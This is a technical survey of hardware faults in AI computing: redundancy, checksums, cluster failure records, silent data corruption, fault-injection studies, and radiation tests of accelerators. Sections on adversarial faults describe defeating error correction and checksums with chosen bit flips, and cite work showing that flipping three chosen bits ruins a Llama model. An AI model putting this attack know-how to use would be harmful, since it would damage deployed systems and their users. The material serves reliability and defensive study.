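Lyons and Vanderkulk proposed making computers more reliable by building each module in triplicate and taking a majority vote on the outputs. Suppose a computer has a 37% chance of lasting its mission. Using three complete copies with a single vote would lower that chance to about 31%. Splitting the computer into 67 modules, each in triplicate with its own voting circuits, would raise it to 95% with 3.2 times the original equipment. The highest they could reach was 98.8%, with six times the original equipment, because beyond that point the voting circuits themselves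 cause too many failures.

Lockstep processors duplicate work at a much finer scale. Two processors execute the same instructions together, and a circuit compares their outputs at every step. This detects faults almost immediately, but it takes two processors to run at the speed of one. *Robust AI* puts the energy use of redundant processing at two to three times the normal amount.

Comparing two accelerators' results to find faults is harder, because healthy ones may add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, avoided this by using a compiler that fixed the order of operations. They paired machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with healthy ones, so any difference had to come from the hardware. Comparing more often slowed the machines, and one faulty machine then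 made errors much less often. Frequent comparisons during a test can therefore make a chip look more reliable than it is in normal use.

For production, Ma and colleagues suggest adding one "shadow" group of chips that repeats the work of a different group at each step. With 100 groups, this would add 1% to the hardware but check each group only about once every 100 steps. The shadow group should catch a chip that constantly makes errors but would probably miss a single stray error.

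*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) proposes repeating a training step only when its update to the model looks harmful. This worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. It requires far less computation than constantly duplicating the work, but it misses errors that don't make the update look harmful.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

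Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model, and it has a convenient property: there is a quick way to calculate what the rows and columns of the answer should add up to. Take this small example:

| First matrix | Second matrix | Correct product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying the first matrix by those two numbers gives 41 and 93, which are the row totals of the correct product. If a fault turns 50 into 58, the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93, so the check fails. A similar check on the columns fails for the second column. Together, the two checks show which entry is wrong and that it is too large by 8.

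In principle, the checks add little work for large matrices, because multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications and the checks take about n². In practice, the overhead depends heavily on the implementation. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, cite a version built into the multiplication program that adds about 9%. In *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability* (2025), ordinary checksums corrected every isolated error with 18–29% overhead but could not correct two errors in the same product.

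Rounding is the main difficulty. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the two totals differ slightly even on perfect hardware, and the check has to ignore small differences. The standard formula for how large a difference to ignore fails for numbers in the 16-bit bfloat16 format.

Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, instead set the tolerance by experiment, using 20,000 fault-free multiplications on one GPU to estimate a threshold that would give one false alarm per million multiplications. The check then caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits, which change a number's scale, and 155 of 200 in the sign bit. It caught none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest fraction bits. Those misses may do little harm, but the check also missed about a quarter of the exponent flips, which is a serious gap.

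Khosla flipped bits in products that had already been computed, which may make the method look more effective than it is. When Napolean and colleagues disturbed a sum while the chip was still computing it, the resulting error was often only 2–9% of a typical entry. According to Khosla, the checksums that Ma and colleagues tried missed the errors on 14 of 15 machines with natural defects, even at higher precision. Three of those machines made no errors in one of Ma's other experiments, so in some of these cases there may have been no errors to detect.

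Napolean and colleagues get better results by checking the product before the chip rounds it to 16 bits. On an H100 GPU, their check takes 0.78 to 3.06 milliseconds for multiplications that take 0.35 to 12.47 milliseconds, so checking the smallest multiplications takes longer than doing them. When the check flags an error, the same chip recalculates the suspect entries, so a permanent defect that spoils both calculations in the same way would escape detection.

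### Radiation-hardened chips

Another approach is to make the chip itself less prone to errors. A particle passing through silicon leaves a trail of electric charge, and a memory cell flips if it collects enough of that charge. Designers of radiation-hardened chips use larger cells that need more charge to flip, insulating layers that limit how much charge a cell collects, and two or three copies of circuits at sensitive points. Special materials and layouts also slow the damage that radiation does over years.

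Radiation hardening takes up space and power, and the market is too small to pay for a new hardened design every year. The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, uses the RAD750, a hardened version of a PowerPC processor from 1997. It runs at about 200 megahertz, roughly a tenth of the clock rate of a modern data-centre GPU, and lacks a GPU's thousands of parallel arithmetic units. A satellite operator who wants to run a large AI model in orbit therefore has little choice but to use commercial chips and add protection around them. Hardening also protects only against radiation, not against software bugs or malicious firmware.

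### When an opponent chooses the errors

An attacker can make the decoder in the eight-bit example accept wrong data by flipping any three bits. Flipping bits 1, 3, 5 and 7 turns 01100110 into 11001100, which is another valid word, so no check fails. Such flips are hard to cause in a real memory chip, but researchers have defeated error correction on some chips.

A partial solution is to have the decoder report errors without correcting them. The same eight check bits can then detect any combination of up to three flipped bits. Four chosen flips can still go undetected, and each bit flipped by a stray particle now forces the system to reload the data or halt the job.

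Checkpoints have a similar weakness. The formula assumes that a failure destroys half an interval of work on average. An attacker who can crash the job just before a save destroys the whole interval of work, and can prevent any progress by doing this every time. Saving at irregular times makes this harder if the attacker cannot see when a save begins.

Voting relies on the copies failing separately. Three identical machines that install the same malicious firmware will produce the same wrong answer, and an attacker who controls the voting circuit doesn't need to compromise any of the machines. Buying the copies from different manufacturers would help, but different chips round numbers differently. The vote would therefore have to allow small differences, and an attacker could try to keep each error small enough to be accepted.

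An attacker who can change several entries can easily fool simple checksums. In the small matrix product, adding 8 to both 19 and 50 and subtracting 8 from both 22 and 43 leaves every row and column total unchanged. Multiplying the entries by secret random numbers before adding them up would make it very hard for an attacker to find changes that cancel out. This would not help if the attacker changed the model's weights in memory before the multiplication began, because the chip would then correctly multiply the wrong numbers. Napolean and colleagues exclude corrupted inputs from their guarantee for the same reason.

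Computers can detect deliberate changes to stored data with a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. An attacker who alters the data without the key has to guess the new tag, and the chance of guessing a 64-bit tag correctly is about one in 18 quintillion. Storing the tag takes memory and checking it takes time, and the tag cannot be used to repair altered data. An attacker who can restore an old copy of both the data and its tag can still pass the check, unless the system keeps a trustworthy record of which version is current.

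## Failure records from large AI clusters

To set a checkpoint interval or decide how many spare machines to buy, an operator needs to know how often the hardware fails. The best evidence comes from organisations that log failures on hundreds or thousands of accelerators. Most of it concerns training, where staff have to find out why each job stopped.

### The Llama 3 record

The best-known failure figures come from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training a 405-billion-parameter language model on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for firmware upgrades and similar work. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every 3.1 hours.

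| Cause | Unexpected interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU's HBM memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 12.9% |
| GPU's on-chip memory, control processor or heat sensors | 42 | 10.0% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7.2% |

Meta attributed about 78% of the 419 interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs accounted for 148 of them, or 35.3%. Meta's table gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but its counts add up to 419 only if 148 is right.

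Even so, the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Staff had to intervene substantially only three times, and software handled the other interruptions. The run had one unexpected interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, and measuring interruptions this way allows comparison between clusters of different sizes.

### Newer and smaller clusters

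*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. With eight GPUs in each server, that is one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours, a rate about 40% lower than for Llama 3. Faulty GPU computation fell to 7.4% of interruptions after Meta fixed specific faults and began isolating faulty chips faster. Memory became the largest cause, at 22.9%, followed by devices on the server's internal data links, at 18%. Meta had earlier seen almost no problems with those devices.

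The same paper gives a much worse figure of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Each recovery took about 10 minutes, so only 44% of the time was useful. At the smaller job's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster that size would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, and the same 10-minute recovery would leave 80% useful time. The 18-minute figure is therefore clearly not a simple extrapolation from the smaller job, though the larger cluster spans several buildings, which might make it less reliable. Meta divided the machine into groups that can keep training while one group restarts, which raised useful time from 44% to 80%.

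*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached 97% useful time in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. It also lists about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. About 17% of these were deliberate restarts to change code or data. The largest group, at 36%, was errors from CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its chips. These errors can come from bad hardware or bad code. For example, the company's largest jobs had 62 illegal memory accesses in one month, 21 caused by infrastructure and 41 by users' code. When a failure produced a clear message, ByteDance typically detected it in about a minute and located it in 2 to 15 minutes, but one job that hung took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand.

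Records from smaller clusters are less detailed. The 504-GPU Korean project in *From Detection to Recovery* used NVIDIA's newer B200 chips in 63 servers, three of them spares, and had 17 failures in 55 days, or one per 39,000 GPU-hours. Faults in the links between GPUs were the most common identified cause, with five cases. Median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when staff did. Only four of 12 series of automatic retries succeeded.

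BLOOM, an open language model, was trained on 384 GPUs, with one to two GPU failures a week, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week in a 480-GPU project, which kept four spare servers for the 60 in use. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the model's developers thought faulty GPUs were more likely because their cluster was brand new, and they had to resubmit the job by hand after each error.

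### Why published rates disagree

University records at first appear to show much higher failure rates. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* covers Delta, a University of Illinois system with 448 A100 and 608 H100 GPUs. The H100s logged 1,821 critical errors in 146 days, or one per 1,200 GPU-hours. This is more than 40 times the Llama 3 rate.

However, 1,737 of those were errors in looking up memory addresses, which a bug in a user's program can cause. Several of the remaining entries can also describe successive stages of a single fault. Counting only the 24 uncorrectable memory errors and three failures of the GPU's control processor gives one failure per 79,000 GPU-hours, close to Meta's newer rate.

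Published failure rates for Meta's older A100 clusters also differ. *GPUAlert* (2026), a paper on a monitoring tool, cites an average of 7.9 hours to the first failure for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, or one failure per 8,100 GPU-hours. Kokolis and colleagues used the same records to project a failure every 14 minutes on 131,072 GPUs, which implies one per 31,000 GPU-hours. The two figures probably count different kinds of failure.

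| System | Event counted | GPU-hours per event |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions | 83,000 |
| Delta, 608 H100s | Uncorrectable memory errors and control-processor failures | 79,000 |
| Meta, 16,384 H100s | Unexpected interruptions | 51,000 |
| Korean project, 504 B200s | Recorded failures | 39,000 |
| BLOOM, 384 GPUs | GPU failures | 32,000–65,000 |
| Meta, jobs on 1,024 A100s | First failure of a job | 8,100 |
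| Delta, 608 H100s | All critical GPU errors | 1,200 |

Bursts of errors distort the comparison too. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, compared 10,693 GPUs in three American supercomputers: Delta, Polaris at Argonne National Laboratory, and Perlmutter at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center. Polaris had over 2,500 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU per day as Delta, but 39,144 of Polaris's 39,837 errors occurred on one day. Counting separate events (44 on Polaris and two on Delta) shrinks the difference in rates to about elevenfold, and two events are too few to establish a rate. Either system's average error count would therefore be a poor basis for a site's planning.

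The reported share of failures from each cause depends just as much on definitions. In ByteDance's Minder system, which *From Detection to Recovery* cites for comparison, memory errors make up 38.9% of faults. Wan and colleagues, at the same company, put GPU memory errors at 0.3% of incidents. Their list also includes overloaded processors, full disks and deliberate restarts, and they may have counted some memory faults as CUDA errors.

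Figures can also change meaning as people repeat them. Wan and colleagues write that hardware failures interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run about every 2.78 hours, but that figure is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance and software bugs. Meta's 78% share for hardware implies a hardware failure about every four hours.

### Processors that miscalculate

Silent data corruption is much harder to count. Early cases showed up as odd behaviour in ordinary software, such as Facebook's zero-size files. The usual estimate is that it affects about one machine in a thousand. Borrill (2026), in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, attributes that figure to Meta's analysis of its own fleet. Meta's 2025 account of its AI hardware also reports about one fault per thousand devices. Both figures come from Meta, so neither independently confirms the other.

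Defect rates also depend on whether they are counted per device or per server. A server with eight accelerators has at least eight devices that could be defective, so if one in a thousand devices were defective, roughly one in 125 servers would contain a defective one.

The 32,000-GPU job provides a rough check on the per-machine estimate. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions to silent corruption or other numerical problems, and investigators traced all of them to seven of about 4,000 servers, or one in 570. The two rates are of the same order of magnitude, but both come from Meta, and the rate from this job counts only servers whose errors were bad enough to stop it.

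*LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Google estimated silent corruption disturbed the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Altenbernd and Wiesner report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has warned that such errors can spread unnoticed through many training steps.

Google has also added checks to thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of their running time, to measure how often defective accelerators make errors. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, by Mitra and colleagues, reports that the median defective accelerator produced about one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking. In separate tests, the median defective CPU produced about one per 1,200 hours. These chips kept making errors, whereas a particle strike usually causes an isolated one.

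The two companies' figures allow a crude comparison. If one in a thousand of the Llama 3 chips was defective and each defective chip made errors at Google's median rate, the 54-day run would have contained about 19 wrong outputs. Meta recorded six interruptions from silent corruption. The number may be lower because some errors did no harm, Meta had removed some bad chips beforehand, or some errors affected the model without anyone noticing.

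### Finding the bad chips

Operators usually begin by screening servers. In the fleet that Ma and colleagues studied, operators test a newly installed server's processors and the communication between its accelerators, then do a short training run. Because the order of calculations is fixed, a healthy server must reproduce a stored set of correct results exactly.

A short test can miss a defective chip that rarely makes errors. If errors occur at random and the median defective accelerator makes one every 1,100 hours, an eight-hour test has less than a 1% chance of catching it. Reaching a 95% chance would take about four and a half months of testing. Some defects show up much sooner, especially if the test resembles the work that triggers them. ByteDance found one set of GPUs that miscalculated only with certain types of data after more than eight hours of stress testing.

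Passing the test once is also not enough. Ma and colleagues note that a healthy server can deteriorate during a training run of several months, and that the operator can test it only when no customer is using it.

Meta therefore repeats the same short training job on individual servers and compares the checkpoints. To make the results repeatable, its engineers turn off some software optimisations, so the test does not exactly reproduce normal operation. In one investigation, they found that 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, had jumped by more than 10 million. They traced these parameters to one server and found the fault there. Such investigations took several hours to several days.

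Whether to remove a machine with a bad history depends on the type of fault. The evidence for removal is strong for chips that miscalculate, since seven servers caused all 37 of Meta's numerical interruptions. It is weaker for ordinary memory errors. Zhu and colleagues found that most affected GPUs on Delta had correctable errors for only one to three weeks, and that the worst GPUs changed over time. They advise against concentrating on the GPUs with the most past errors.

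### What the records leave out

Failure logs include only detected errors, so a cluster with few reported cases of silent data corruption might have excellent chips or poor tests. Better detection can make a cluster look less reliable because more of its errors are recorded.

Failure counts also often leave out machines that only slow down. In the Korean project, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, and slow training was a common reason. The operators had no measure of speed at each training step, so they noticed slowdowns only by comparing sessions.

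Failure logs can be incomplete and hard to verify. Perlmutter's database lost several months of data, and Polaris did not record the small memory errors that its hardware corrected. NVIDIA's driver, which supplies most GPU error codes, is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check exactly what it records.

Companies also choose what to publish. Meta and ByteDance describe their clusters in papers that present a new model or recovery system, and a company has less reason to write about a cluster that performed badly. This bias probably affects the reported figures for useful time more than those for failure rates, because frequent failures help justify a paper on recovery.

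These records cover failing parts, not the loss of a whole building, and none come from a classified or isolated system. They also contain little about inference, the everyday use of a finished model, which is a serious gap for an intelligence agency that mainly runs models developed elsewhere. A corrupted calculation in training may eventually disturb the measurements that engineers watch, but in inference it may produce only one wrong answer, with nothing to compare it against.

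### Which figures apply to a small secure site

Of the findings from large clusters, the rate of outright failures probably carries over best to an isolated site with 64 GPUs in eight servers. Clusters of 384 to 32,000 GPUs, with several generations of chips, had broadly similar rates once the counts were comparable. At one failure per 39,000 to 83,000 GPU-hours, the site would have one about every four to eight weeks. New hardware might fail more often at first, as the Salamandra team suspected, and a less busy site might have fewer failures.

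Few of these failures should require a new chip. Illinois replaced four of its 448 A100s in 895 days and two of its 608 H100s in 146 days. At those rates, a 64-GPU site would replace one GPU about every two to four years, although six replacements are too few to forecast with confidence. Most other faults need a reset or a restart, which local staff can do if they have the training and the authority.

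Recovery times from these clusters are a poor guide to recovery times at the secure site. Failed servers at Illinois returned to service in an average of 0.88 hours for A100s and 2.2 hours for H100s, which kept each server available more than 99% of the time. If the secure site had a failure every 40 days and had to wait 20 days for a technician with the right clearance, an average of half a server would be out of action, or about 6% of the site's capacity. With a 2.2-hour repair, the loss would be about 0.03%.

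Small sites also need proportionally more spares than large ones. The Illinois researchers calculated that a month-long job on 608 GPUs would need 5% more GPUs as spares, or 2% if recovery took five minutes. For a site with eight servers, 5% is less than half a server, but the site has to buy a whole one.

The 97% useful time at ByteDance would be an especially poor guide for an isolated site, because it depends on automatic recovery and engineers who know the system well. Outside help also matters. In the Korean project, five organisations shared their monitoring data to diagnose a storage problem that appeared with about 60 servers but not in tests on two to four. An isolated site may be unable to send its logs to a manufacturer, and may receive corrected drivers and firmware later than other sites. That delay could be serious, as one firmware bug at Meta left storage drives unable to accept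 new data.

Estimates of silent corruption are too uncertain to give more than a range. If one device in a thousand is defective, the 64-GPU site would have about a 6% chance of having at least one, while at Meta's rate of seven servers in 4,000 the chance would be about 1.4%. The site can still use the standard screening method, because staff can carry in a disk with the correct results for a fixed test job. They should repeat the test throughout the machines' life and, for an important decision, run the same question on a second server.

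## Fault-injection and radiation tests of AI workloads

Researchers study how unrecorded errors affect a model by causing errors on purpose and comparing the result with a fault-free run. They can cause the errors in a simulation of the chip's circuits, with software running on a real chip, or by putting the chip in a particle beam.

### Three ways to cause an error

A circuit simulation works from the chip's design files, which few people outside the manufacturer have. A program calculates the output of every logic gate, and the researcher imitates a defect by holding one wire permanently at 0 or 1 (a "stuck-at fault"). The simulation shows how the error spreads through the circuit and whether the chip's protections catch it. It is so slow that researchers simulate only short calculations on part of a chip, never the training of a whole language model.

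Software injection runs on a real chip at close to normal speed. A tool changes a value while the model is running, for example by flipping bits in a register just before a multiplication and restoring them afterwards. Researchers can repeat the experiment thousands of times and choose where the error occurs. But they also have to choose what the error looks like, and the results are misleading if real faults cause different errors.

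Particle-beam tests expose a real chip to real particles, so researchers do not have to guess what faults radiation would cause. However, they cannot aim at a single transistor and often cannot tell afterwards which component a particle hit. Beams also do not reproduce faults from worn wires or factory defects, and beam time is scarce. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), which tested a small neural network, tried only one of two configurations in its long runs because beam time was limited.

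Some studies combine methods. *Trikarenos* (2024) tested a fault-tolerant processor, using a beam to measure how often errors occurred and a simulation to relate them to particular circuits. *LLM-PRISM* recorded error patterns in a circuit simulation and replayed them in software.

### Why the position of the bit matters

The 16-bit floating-point format FP16 has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. For ordinary numbers, the value is:

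2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary, and a fraction of zero. If the top exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. If the last fraction bit flips instead, the weight becomes 0.5 × (1 + 1/1024), or about 0.5005.

BF16 (bfloat16) has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. It is less precise than FP16 but covers a much wider range of numbers, so a flipped exponent bit can change a value by a much larger factor.

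| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.5 | Result in FP16 | Result in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 |
| Last fraction bit | About 0.5005 | About 0.5039 |

The effect of a bit flip also depends on the starting value. Flipping the top exponent bit of 1.0 gives infinity in either format. In 4.0 that bit is already 1, so flipping it shrinks the number to about 0.00006 in FP16. Most weights in a language model are well below 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it makes them far larger.

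### What a defective GPU does to its results

Many tests of AI models flip one randomly chosen bit at a time. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether defective GPUs make errors of that kind. The team, mostly from NVIDIA, simulated part of a production-class data-centre GPU gate by gate. They injected one stuck-at fault at a time while the simulated chip ran 63 short programs, such as additions and matrix multiplications. This took over three million hours of simulator time, even though the simulation included only two of the GPU's many processing blocks.

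About 25,000 combinations of fault and program produced silent corruption. Another 28,000 made the program hang or triggered an error report. The silent cases contained some 600 million wrong values:

| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another valid number | 48.31% |
| Infinity or "not a number" (NaN) | 1.01% |

Fewer than 40% of the wrong but valid numbers differed from the correct value in only one bit. Tung and colleagues contrast this with reports of 72–98% for ordinary processors. Bit flips were most common in the lowest bits and rarest in the exponent, which has simpler circuits. Wrong values also tended to appear at regular intervals in memory, probably because a GPU processes data in groups that share circuits.

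Faults in the control circuits that schedule work often corrupted 20–75% of a processing block's output, mostly by leaving zeros in place of results. Faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted fewer values, but most possible faults are in those units because they take up most of the chip.

Random single-bit flips poorly represent the errors of a defective GPU. In BF16, half of them land in the exponent, so a test that uses them produces enormous numbers more often than a real defect does. The test also omits the most common error, a missing result, and changes one value where a real defect may corrupt thousands. An AI model could pass such a test and still fail when a whole block of its calculations turns to zero. Single flips are a more reasonable way to represent a particle striking a memory cell.

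The result also casts doubt on software that looks for corruption by checking for infinities and NaNs, although such a check may catch well over 1% of faults. The 1% figure is a share of wrong values, and the average silent case contained about 24,000 of them, so one NaN among them would be enough to raise an alarm. The share of zeros also depends partly on the set-up. The test programs started with zeros in their output memory, so a result that the chip never wrote showed up as zero. In normal use, that memory might contain an old result, which would be harder to recognise as wrong.

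### Training with one faulty chip

*LLM-PRISM*, also written mostly by NVIDIA researchers, studied how permanent defects affect training. The researchers collected over 6,000 error patterns from circuit simulations of the H100 and replayed them while training two small GPT-2 language models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. They completed 7,664 training runs on 16 GPUs, one of which imitated a defective chip. Some of the simulated defects corrupted every training step, while others corrupted only about one step in a thousand.

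The researchers judged each finished model by its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token. Lower is better, and the smaller model reached 28.54 without faults. They counted a result within 1% of that as unchanged, since fault-free runs varied by about as much. The smaller model's results were:

| Number format | Unchanged | Perplexity changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
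| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The researchers chose how often each defect acted, so these percentages do not predict what a real defect will do. The comparison between formats is more useful. *LLM-PRISM* ranks FP8 as the most resilient format because its perplexity varied least among the runs that finished, but FP8 runs also crashed most often. An operator with good checkpoints might still prefer FP8, because they would notice a crash and could recover from it, but might deploy a damaged model without noticing.

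Faults that acted in no more than one training step in a hundred usually left the final perplexity normal. Errors in the weight gradients, the numbers the training program uses to adjust each weight, also did little harm. The program averages these gradients over all 16 GPUs, which divides one chip's error by 16, and then smooths them over many steps. Errors in the model's intermediate results are not diluted this way and were much more dangerous.

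Damage became common when the defect acted on at least one step in 20. Sometimes the calculation filled with NaNs and training collapsed. A standard safeguard, which skips an update when the measured error becomes infinite or NaN, turned many of these crashes into brief interruptions, but it couldn't help when the wrong numbers stayed finite. In FP16, a defect that acted at every step left the median perplexity at a near-normal 28.58, but the worst 5% of finished runs had perplexities of about 192 or more.

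The least visible harm was a slow, steady drift of the weights away from those of the fault-free run. The training curve looked normal, so engineers who watched only the curve would probably miss the drift. Different weights are not necessarily worse, but the larger models that had drifted scored lower on two language tests, even though their perplexity was close to normal.

Altenbernd and Wiesner studied intermittent faults by flipping chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. They used one GPU and models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters in BF16. In the smallest model, a flip in any of the top three exponent bits led to NaNs, and a flip in either of the next two made the model measurably worse. Flips in the sign bit, the fraction bits and the lowest three exponent bits had no measurable effect.

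Together with the gate-level study, this helps explain why so many training runs survive. Defects least often hit the bits that matter most. The explanation is incomplete because Altenbernd and Wiesner did not test zeroed results or large blocks of wrong values.

Both training studies found that the frequency of faults is important. Altenbernd and Wiesner measured an evaluation loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 4.30 after 1,000 steps without faults.

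| How often the fault acted | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 |
| One step in 10 | 4.77 |
| One step in 100 | 4.33 |
| One step in 1,000 | 4.30 |

Two studies disagree about where in training faults do the most harm. Training has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates the gradients. Altenbernd and Wiesner found lasting harm almost only from faults in the backward pass, whereas NVIDIA's *LLM-PRISM* reports that faults in forward results were also dangerous. The difference may come from the size of the errors, since *LLM-PRISM* corrupted patches of finished results, while Altenbernd and Wiesner altered individual inputs.

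Gradient clipping, a safeguard that training programs usually use to scale down very large gradients, can make the effects of a fault worse. If a fault makes the overall size of the gradients infinite, the scaling factor becomes zero, and the program discards everything it learned in that step. On a large cluster, a single faulty chip could waste the work of thousands of healthy ones.

In longer runs of 10,000 steps, Altenbernd and Wiesner injected a fault about every 100 steps, in the places where faults did the most harm. Perplexity rose by roughly 8–13%, and each fault set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps. Repeating suspicious steps returned the results to normal and slowed training by about 1% or less. But the researchers switched the fault off during each repeat, so their result does not show that the method works on a chip that repeats the same error.

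Both studies tested fault rates far higher than those of most defective chips. Google's median defective accelerator made one wrong output in about 1,100 hours, or one in 400,000 steps if a step takes ten seconds. At that rate, a typical defective chip would probably do little harm to a training run. The main danger comes from the few chips that make errors constantly, although nobody has run experiments on this scale with models as large as those now in service.

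### Random flips and chosen flips

These experiments imitate accidental faults, which can damage a trained model. Altenbernd and Wiesner cite work by Sun and colleagues, who found that random bit flips degraded language models' output more than earlier researchers had assumed, and that larger models were no more resistant. According to *LLM-PRISM*, that study covered more than 13 million runs.

An attacker who knows the model can do much more damage than random faults, with far fewer bit flips. Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *GenBFA*, searched an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for its most damaging bits. Flipping three of them reduced its score on a standard multiple-choice exam from 67% to zero. With eight bits per weight, the model has about 64 billion bits, so a random flip would hit one of those three about once in 21 billion tries. Other bits may be just as damaging,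 so the true odds of accidental flips ruining the model are higher, but still far lower than the attacker's odds.

One well-placed bit flip can ruin other kinds of model too, as the GPUHammer attack on a workstation graphics card showed with an image-recognition model.

A good result in a random test is almost no evidence of safety against an attacker, because an attacker would pick the few bits whose flips ruin the model, including exponent bits that ordinary defects seldom reach. The attacker might also avoid causing an obvious failure and instead flip bits that change only certain answers, which operators would find much harder to notice.

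An attacker must know which bits to flip, have the model's weights, and be able to flip those particular bits in a running machine. Open models have public weights, so an agency that uses one unchanged loses the protection of keeping the weights secret. Further training on private data changes the weights but may leave many of the same weaknesses, so an agency should test it before relying on it as a defence.

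### AI chips in particle beams

Satellites are exposed to far more radiation than computers on the ground. Radiation causes sudden errors and also damages chips slowly, as charge builds up in their insulating layers. Engineers measure the slow damage by the absorbed dose, in rads. NASA's *NVidia GTX 1050 GPU SEE Test Report* describes an early test of a consumer GPU in a proton beam in April 2017. Interest in such tests has since grown because companies want to run large models in orbit. Radiation-hardened chips are slow and too expensive for this purpose, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026).

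Google tested its Trillium accelerator, a tensor processing unit (TPU), for use in a proposed space-based AI system. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, in which the chip and its host server ran memory tests, calculations and a language-type model in a 67-megaelectronvolt proton beam. The paper estimates that a well-shielded chip in the planned low orbit would absorb about 150 rads a year, or 750 over a five-year mission.

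The high-bandwidth memory was the first part to show signs of accumulated damage, at 2,000 rads, almost three times the mission dose. The other tests kept running up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose the team tried on one chip, and no part failed permanently from accumulated dose.

Sudden errors were much more of a problem. The last column below converts Google's measurements to the expected dose in orbit.

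| Event | Average dose per event | Expected in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error in a model run | 14–20 rads | 8–10 a year per chip |
| Memory error that ECC detects but cannot repair | 44 rads | 3–4 a year per chip |
| Crash caused by the host's memory | 400 rads | One every 2.7 years |
| Crash caused by the host's processor | 450 rads | One every 3 years |
| Crash of the accelerator system | 5,000 rads | One every 33 years per chip |

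Most of the silent errors came from the processor's logic and its small on-chip memory. Google's typical figure is one silent error per 17 rads. At that rate, a healthy TPU in orbit would have a silent error about every 1,000 hours, which is close to the rate of Google's median defective accelerator on the ground.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that if the chip produced one answer a second, about one answer in three million would be affected, which they consider acceptable for everyday use. They are less sure about training. With 1,000 chips working on one model, a silent error would occur about once an hour, and each error could spread to the whole cluster.

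Beam tests deliver radiation much faster than chips receive it in use. Even at its lowest setting, Google's beam delivered a year's dose in 75 minutes. It also contained only protons, while cosmic rays include heavier particles that can do more damage in a single strike. Researchers test for that damage with heavy-ion beams. Space Daily, relying on EdgeCortix's account, reports that the company's Sakura II, a smaller AI chip, went through such a test under a NASA programme without any destructive events.

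Google has begun to check its estimates in space. *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (NPR, 2026) describes a satellite with four TPUs that can run a small language model for only 15 minutes at a time because of heat. *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) reports that by the end of October the satellite had returned an answer, the first from a data-centre TPU in orbit. Four chips running continuously should produce about 35 silent errors a year. If they run a sixth of the time, they might produce six, so it could take years to measure the rate precisely.

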